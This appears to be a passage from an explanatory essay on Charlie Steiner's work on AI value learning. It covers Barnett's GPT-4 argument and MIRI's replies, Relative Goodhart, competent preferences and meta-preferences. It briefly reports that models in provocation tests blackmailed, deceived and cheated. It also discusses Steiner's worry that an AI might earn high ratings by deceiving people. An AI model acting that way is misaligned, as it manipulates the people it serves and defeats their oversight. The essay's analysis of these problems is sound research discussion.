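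The evidence on premise 3 is mixed. Several of the cognitive models that predicted less accurately than Centaur are agent-shaped, meaning that they describe a person as valuing outcomes and choosing accordingly. This fits the idea that accuracy favors other kinds of model. In one experiment, however, an understandable model fit the data about as well as Centaur. Participants chose between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. Binz and colleagues had another language model, DeepSeek-R1, suggest a strategy in words, which they turned into a formula. On a measure of fit that penalizes extra parameters, where lower is better, the formula scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5. The researchers then looked at the choices that only Centaur had predicted, and saw that people sometimes sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. A revised formula that allowed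 for this scored 71.7. Centaur's predictions therefore helped the researchers find a simple explanation, although they had to look for it themselves. The formula describes how people weigh advice about products, but it doesn't describe what they want in life.

### What GPT-4 can state about values

Language models can also answer questions about values, a possibility Steiner raised when discussing GPT-2. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) argues that GPT-4 should make people more optimistic about this part of alignment. Barnett was responding to researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), not to Steiner. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had written about a genie that is asked to get someone's mother out of a burning building and throws her out. GPT-4 generally does what a person means and gives reasonable answers to ethical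 questions.

Barnett separated three problems: getting an AI to understand human values, specifying those values in a function that people can consult to learn how good any outcome is, and making an AI care about that function. An AI that understands human values might still lie about them or stay silent. He claimed progress only on specification. He thought GPT-4 was approaching the judgment of an average human, and that people might soon be able to ask a successor whether an outcome was good and use its answers as the function.

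The main reply from MIRI's side was that the hard part had always been making an AI care about human values. Nate Soares recalled people arguing that an AI could of course learn about values from Wikipedia, but that "the hard bit is in making it care". Barnett answered that MIRI had expected both the learning and the caring to be hard, and quoted Soares's 2016 paper, which said that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". Steiner was concerned with the same extraction problem. Barnett seems right on this point, since extracting an ordinary person's judgments from a language model has turned out to be fairly easy.

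Others in the debate noticed that the two sides meant different things by "human values". Barnett meant roughly what people say when asked, while MIRI meant what people would conclude after reflecting much better than anyone has so far. Barnett thought it unreasonable to demand better moral judgment than humans have. Steiner does demand it, because he wants an AI to improve on the flawed answers it learned from. GPT-4's good answers to familiar questions are weak evidence that an AI could do that.

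GPT-4 also doesn't show that prediction is enough. OpenAI trained it to predict text and then trained it further on human feedback. In its earlier work on InstructGPT, OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. By predicting text, the larger model had learned a great deal about what people want, but using that knowledge well took training aimed at people's intentions. This fits Steiner's conclusion fairly well. His doubts about typing the name of a concept hold up less well, because the "cheat" works for everyday purposes, though he predicted that it would fail only in the limit of large resources.

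A model that can state human values may not act on them. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett grants that GPT-4 might predict human morality without caring about it, but finds it more plausible that its good behavior generalizes naturally. By 2026 some researchers had become much less worried. One of them, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, had left his AI safety job because he thought current methods would be enough. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes him as saying that models trained on human text understand human values "fairly innately now". But in tests designed to provoke misbehavior, models had blackmailed, deceived and cheated despite their knowledge of human values. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, told Transformer that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because models weren't yet really superhuman. The optimists' evidence came mostly from situations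 in which people could still check the model's judgment against their own.

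## How the argument led to the "Reducing Goodhart" sequence

In 2021 Steiner wanted to write about AI designs that escape Goodhart's law, the observation that optimizing a proxy tends to break its link with what was wanted. As he wrote, he became convinced that this framing had him talking "complete nonsense". The law compares what an AI pursues with what people truly want, and he didn't think people had a single set of true wants. In *Reducing Goodhart*, a sequence of five posts, he looked for a version of the law that doesn't depend on one. He began the sequence on 26 August, finished it that November, and later rewrote the posts thoroughly.

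The sequence combines two of Steiner's ideas from 2019, the May essay's claim that there is no right human model and a March post's argument that humans aren't agents. In the introduction to the sequence, he credits the blogger Scott Alexander and Stuart Armstrong with the claim that people have no true values. He had already referred readers of the March post to the same essay by Alexander, so he himself connects that post to the sequence. The connection to the May essay is an inference from content, based mostly on a problem that he left open in both the essay and the sequence.

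### Why humans aren't agents

The March post starts with a thermostat that turns on the furnace whenever the house is colder than its setting. You can describe it as wanting the house to be warm. But if someone blocks the vents to the upper floor, the thermostat does nothing and behaves as if it wanted only the ground floor to be warm. You can keep adjusting the description to cover more cases like this, until the thermostat "wants" to send a signal whenever one voltage is lower than another. At that point, you might as well describe the thermostat in terms of physics instead of wants.

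Steiner thinks people are like this too. In the environment of our ancestors, he would behave like someone who wants fresh fruit and vegetables. When Doritos are available, he eats those instead, so you would describe him as wanting things that taste good. If someone injected him with heroin, he would behave as if he wanted more, which you could predict better from anatomy and chemistry than from his tastes. Each description works within some range of conditions, but he denies that any one of them is the level at which his True Values are found.

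One commenter objected that anyone who builds an AI wants something from it, and so is an agent in at least that respect. Steiner agreed that people want things in the ordinary sense, meaning it is useful to describe them that way. He denied only that a person's physical state determines one privileged set of wants. Alexander compares this to train lines that share a track and then separate. Steiner said that once they separate, it doesn't help to ask which train you Really Wanted.

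### Absolute and Relative Goodhart

Steiner explains Goodhart's law with a school test. Suppose we want students to get a general education, and their scores on a short test of 100 questions correlate with how much they know. If schools then do whatever raises the scores, they will teach the answers to those 100 questions and nothing else, and education will get worse.

Even an unbiased proxy misleads us when we select for high values of it. Suppose the proxy *U* is what we want, *V*, plus random noise, and that *V* and the noise both follow bell curves with a mean of zero and the same spread. On average, half of any score is then noise, so a school with a *U* of 4 has an expected *V* of 2. Optimization can also push the world into extreme conditions where *U* and *V* are no longer correlated as before, or raise *U* in a way that doesn't affect *V*, as memorizing the answers does.

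When the proxy is whatever an AI has learned about human values, *V* stands for people's True Values. Steiner calls this picture Absolute Goodhart. It makes value learning look hopeless, because the True Values are a tiny target and a powerful optimizer causes disaster even if the learned values are only slightly wrong. Steiner responds by denying that *V* exists. The values anyone extracts from a person depend on prior decisions about which atoms count as part of her and what to do if she says different things at different times.

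Steiner's clearest example is a reluctant addict. Suppose a man buys heroin every day but also begs his sister to hide his money. You can say that he wants heroin and sometimes feels guilty, or that he wants to quit and the addiction overpowers him. People can agree on all the facts and still disagree about which description is right.

Relative Goodhart drops *V* and compares one model of human values only with other reasonable models, especially the ones we find obvious when we talk about ourselves. The law then becomes a warning that making the world extremely good according to one interpretation of human values is often bad according to others. An AI that gives the addict unlimited heroin does very well on one interpretation and terribly on another. Anyone who has two models can make this comparison, even though nobody can check an AI's work against True Values.

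This changes how an AI should treat disagreement between models. Steiner imagines ten models of your taste in food. Nine rate some meal 2 out of 10, and the last one rates it 1,000 out of 10. The average is about 102, so an AI that maximized the average would serve you this meal rather than one that all ten models rate 9. That would be the right choice if exactly one model were true and all ten were equally likely to be the true one. Steiner thinks none of them is, so the AI can reasonably give more weight to the low ratings just because the models disagree. Someone who believes in True Values could also distrust the outlier, but would need a separate reason to think it false.

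Steiner wants an AI to be reluctant to take the world outside what he calls the models' domain of validity, the range of situations in which reasonable models roughly agree about what we want. Models fitted to the same data tend to agree near the data and diverge farther away. A commenter pointed out that noise alone doesn't lead to bad choices, since the option with the highest rating is still the best bet if all the ratings are equally noisy. Steiner agreed, and said the problem arises when ratings are much less certain for some options than for others.

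### Competent preferences

In easy cases nearly all reasonable models give the same answer, and Steiner wanted to explain what makes these cases easy without appealing to True Values. He calls a preference competent if treating a person as having it is very useful for predicting what she does. One possible measure is the number of bits by which a model improves our predictions, minus the number of bits needed to write the model down. Only agent-shaped models are eligible, because we can't learn a person's preferences from a model that doesn't describe her as having any.

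His example is a group of dolphin trainers who wanted a clean pool and gave the dolphins a fish for each piece of trash they brought. The dolphins learned to hoard trash and tear it up to deliver more pieces. In an illustration with invented numbers, an AI watches the trainers make 100 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to keep rewarding scraps. A random guess assigns each decision a probability of 50 percent. A model in which the trainers want a clean pool assigns 90 percent to each decision they actually make, a gain over random guessing of log₂(0.9/0.5), or about 0.85 bits per decision. A model in which they want the pool full of small pieces of trash explains why they rewarded scraps but not why they were annoyed, and it assigns only 60 percent.

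| Model of the trainers | Bits gained | Bits to write down | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| They want a clean pool | 85 | 20 | 65 |
| They want a pool full of scraps | 26 | 20 | 6 |
| A flowchart of their habits, with no wants in it | 93 | 20 | 73, but not eligible |

The clean pool leads by 59 bits. Steiner calls a preference with such a large lead one-sided. The dolphins' trick violated this preference, so we can say that the trainers didn't get what they wanted.

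The flowchart would beat both of the other models if it were eligible, and this is the same problem that the May essay raised. In *The artificial intentional stance*, Steiner had doubted that training for predictive power under constraints would lead an AI to model people as people do, since the psychological models that people use have changed over history. The competence measure rewards this kind of constrained prediction, so Steiner has to rely mostly on the restriction to agent-shaped models to exclude models like the flowchart. He admits that his definition of agent-shaped models is "somewhat magical", meaning that it should be possible but he doesn't know how to do it.

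An AI with such models could avoid the main flaw in his 2018 design. It might predict people's labels less accurately, but it could represent the difference between something being good and someone calling it good.

The measure fails where people cannot judge what an AI offers them. One of Steiner's examples is destructive uploading, which copies someone's mind into a computer but destroys the brain. Suppose people's answers about it depend on how the question is worded and which arguments they read first. If a model in which they want to be uploaded and a model in which they don't both predict those answers at 50 percent, each model gains nothing, uses 20 bits and scores −20. Nobody then has a competent preference against being uploaded, so an AI that checked only for violations of such preferences could go ahead, though Steiner still feels that something has gone wrong.

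### Letting people decide how to be modeled

His explanation is that such an AI may have ignored people's meta-preferences, their preferences about how others infer and model what they want. In *New year, new research agenda post*, from January 2022, Steiner gives the example of a smoker. Assuming that he wants cigarettes predicts his behavior well, but he would like others to treat this as an addiction rather than a "true" preference. People also have meta-preferences about how to settle conflicts between their preferences. Steiner likes dancing and the taste of sugar, and he finds it obvious that an AI shouldn't resolve this by keeping him at home to eat sugar all day. He also doesn't want an AI to use the most detailed model of him, which might imply that he wants to follow the laws of physics.

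In 2019 Steiner saw no end to the regress in which a machine needs a standard for modeling people as humans do, and then another standard for learning the first. His later answer is to make the process circular. The AI starts with some rules for modeling people and uses them to infer what people want, including how they want to be modeled. It then adjusts the rules slightly to fit those wants and repeats the process. After the first pass it might conclude that the smoker wants cigarettes but also wants people to discount that desire, and on the next pass it would do so. Steiner says that this is self-referential and that he thinks this is acceptable.

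The circle still needs a starting point, and Steiner grants that this affects where the AI ends up. At the very least, someone has to tell it to learn the values of humans and not those of, say, evolution. If the starting rules are bad enough, the AI will misread people's meta-preferences along with everything else, and may take their protests as a sign that it is doing well. The regress is no longer infinite, but choosing the starting rules raises the question from the May essay again. The last post lists it first among the unsolved problems: how to bias a world model toward agent-shaped models of humans, or how to find such models inside a larger one. In 2019, Steiner didn't know how to write a penalty that would do this.

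### Objections to doing without True Values

The first version of the introduction listed the choices that anyone inferring a person's values has to make, such as which physical system to study and how to extend the person's preferences to new contexts. A commenter replied that this shows only that a person's true values are hard to find or define, not that they don't exist. Steiner answered that he was mostly arguing against grading an AI by comparing its results with a person's actual utility function. The commenter found this confusing, since a standard can be too hard to apply without being wrong.

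The commenter was right about the list, which no longer appears in the rewritten introduction. Steiner makes a stronger argument in the last post, where he says that even the exact state of his brain might allow different inferences about what he wants. If so, it is hard to see what further fact could make one of them true. But he doesn't prove that the brain allows this. Armstrong and Mindermann come closest to showing this, with their argument that even someone who could look inside a brain would need normative assumptions to interpret it.

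Another researcher offered a counterexample. Suppose a programmer writes a utility function into a robot. The robot consists of atoms, just as a person does, and a description of its circuits might suggest different goals from a description of its software. Yet "the utility function I wrote" refers to exactly one thing, so something can have many descriptions and still have a privileged one. Steiner thought a machine might be able to point to the place where its values are stored, whereas people have to specify theirs by how they affect behavior. He compared human values to fractions that approximate pi. The fraction 22/7 is easy to remember and 355/113 is more precise, but neither is the true one. The comparison works only if people contain nothing like the robot's line of code, and the counterexample doesn't settle whether they do.

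A more practical objection concerns new technology. Steiner told a commenter that he wouldn't trust his own judgment in very strange situations, and that he would want a trustworthy AI to examine them and then avoid them. The commenter answered that sometimes every option is strange, especially if we want AI to invent things, so caution about the unfamiliar can't be the whole solution. The fourth post contains part of a reply, because a domain of validity depends on whether different models of our preferences give similar results, not on whether something has happened before. A cure for cancer would be new, but nearly every reasonable model would rate it as good. Uploading would also be new, but the models would differ on whether we want it. An AI that refused every change on which the models differ would give up a good deal, and Steiner concedes that the losses from staying close to the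 familiar can be heavy.

The same commenter reported Armstrong's view that the process has to end in a utility function, because an AI that maximizes one has no reason to revise its own preferences. An AI without one might prefer oranges whenever it holds an apple and apples whenever it holds an orange, and would have good reason to revise those preferences. Steiner would rather get better at working with preferences that don't form a utility function. Another commenter had suggested building a large utility function out of small ones, each covering a single environment. Steiner replied that people aren't rational maximizers at any scale, so even the smallest functions would have the same problem as the large one.

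Steiner and Armstrong may disagree less than this suggests. Steiner credits Armstrong with the idea that human preferences are under-defined and that we can just pick a way of completing them that seems good to us. If an AI ends up with a consistent utility function, that function can come from such choices even if no person had it beforehand.

### The 2022 agenda and after

Steiner's plan in *New year, new research agenda post* was to understand what people want from superintelligent AI well enough to write down how it should model them. He proposed to solve the problem first for a computer with unlimited power, which would remove the practical difficulties and leave the conceptual ones. The computer would generate a vast number of models of the world, each with some claim about what a person values. One model might treat "Charlie is dancing" as a basic fact and predict that he will eat,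 take the bus and then dance. The AI would score the models, use the good ones to judge plans, and adjust its scoring rules to fit what it had learned about meta-preferences. Steiner called the steps he couldn't yet carry out "miracles" and listed about ten. One was to find rules that favor models with human-scale values over models with values stated in terms of fundamental physics.

The main alternative was prosaic alignment, which means using existing machine learning methods to get good behavior without first working out a theory of values, for example by training a large language model on human preferences. Steiner wrote that this "could work", and he admitted that his preference for solving the problem "the right way" was partly idealism. This is consistent with his 2019 argument that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a usable account of what people want, since a method based on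 prediction might still succeed.

Steiner's practical worry was about edge cases. If designers assume that nobody can manipulate people, an AI that gets high ratings by deceiving people will infer that they love being deceived. This is hard to rule out without meta-preferences, because calling something manipulation means disowning some of the choices it led you to make. A language model that imitates people also doesn't separate their values from the conclusions they happen to reach. It might not endorse the steps that lead to a cure for cancer, because people wouldn't know to endorse them. Steiner also worried that, under his own plan, people could wrongly convince themselves that they had solved a philosophical problem and then hand over control too early.

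Steiner has kept to the sequence's main claim. In December 2022 he published a short post urging people to talk less about "the human's utility function", and he has since said that he still endorses the sequence. In a later exchange, he wrote that it isn't easy to say what a person's goal is, and asked whether his own is to survive. He pointed out that he takes risks such as driving, and that he chose to move to a new city and make new friends, which in some sense made him a different person. A commenter replied that there seems to be a fact about what a person wants overall, and that without one there would be no fact about whether an AI is aligned with that person. Steiner didn't find the appeal to how things seem very convincing, because more than one combination of values and mistakes can explain the same behavior.

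He referred the commenter to the sequence for what this means for alignment. Under Relative Goodhart, an AI can still be plainly misaligned if it makes the world terrible on every reasonable interpretation of what someone wants. Where the interpretations conflict, Relative Goodhart doesn't provide an answer by itself, and the AI has to rely on what it has learned of that person's meta-preferences.
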